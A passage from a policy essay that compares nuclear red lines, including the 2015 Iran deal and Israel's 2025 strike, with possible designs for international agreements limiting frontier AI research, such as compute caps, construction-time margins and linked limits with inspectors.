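A government could draw a single line at a capability such as fully automated research, as supporters of MAIM propose. Reagan's five percent enrichment limit was clearer, but he did not enforce it, and a threat against a nuclear-armed rival would be riskier to carry out. Netanyahu's 2012 limit is more encouraging because Iran stayed below it at the time. But inspectors published the size of Iran's uranium stockpile every few months, and nobody publishes comparable information about AI laboratories.

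A single line would work better if it applied to something physical, such as the chips or computing power that MIRI would restrict. However, Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on the computing power used to train a model would not stop progress, because developers would keep finding better data and algorithms.

The alternative is to require a margin of time, as in the 2015 deal. The one-year margin was useful for choosing that deal's limits, but experts disagreed too much about its true length for it to have worked as a trigger for an attack. Estimates for AI would vary more and go out of date faster. Finke bases his version on construction time, which is easier to measure. He suggests that states should be able to leave an agreement on four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long.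 They could then respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete. This would not help against a member that cheated in secret, and no government could prove that a rival's margin had fallen from seven months to five. A time margin therefore makes more sense as a standard for reviewing other limits than as a red line.

Linking several limits has the best record, because the main limits of the 2015 deal held until the United States left. An AI agreement might combine caps on training, limits on the computing power AI agents use for research, and inspectors with access to unreleased models. It could also require both countries to do the same safety research. In Gan's example, this makes cooperation more valuable and keeps the agreement worthwhile for 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

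The 2015 deal did not have graded responses, and Adelman's proposal to suspend arms sales to Pakistan was never tried. Iran's record is discouraging because it answered censures and sabotage by enriching more, but by then the United States had already withdrawn the benefits of the deal, so Iran had little to lose. A country that was still gaining from an AI agreement might react differently if its partner suspended one benefit or resumed one kind of research. No nuclear case tested linked limits and graded responses together. The design also needs both governments to accept inspectors, and Iran's behaviour since the bombing suggests that threats of attack make that harder.

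If governments kept their red lines on AI research deliberately ambiguous, they would not have to define a threshold. Ambiguity left Israel free to choose when to attack in June 2025, but it was less useful for restraining Iran, which could not have known what further step would trigger an attack. Iran's own vague threats to reconsider its nuclear policy did not stop Israel from attacking either.

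Israel could be vague about its red lines because it had excellent intelligence on a weaker opponent. Neither the United States nor China could count on having such good intelligence on the other, or on being the stronger side.
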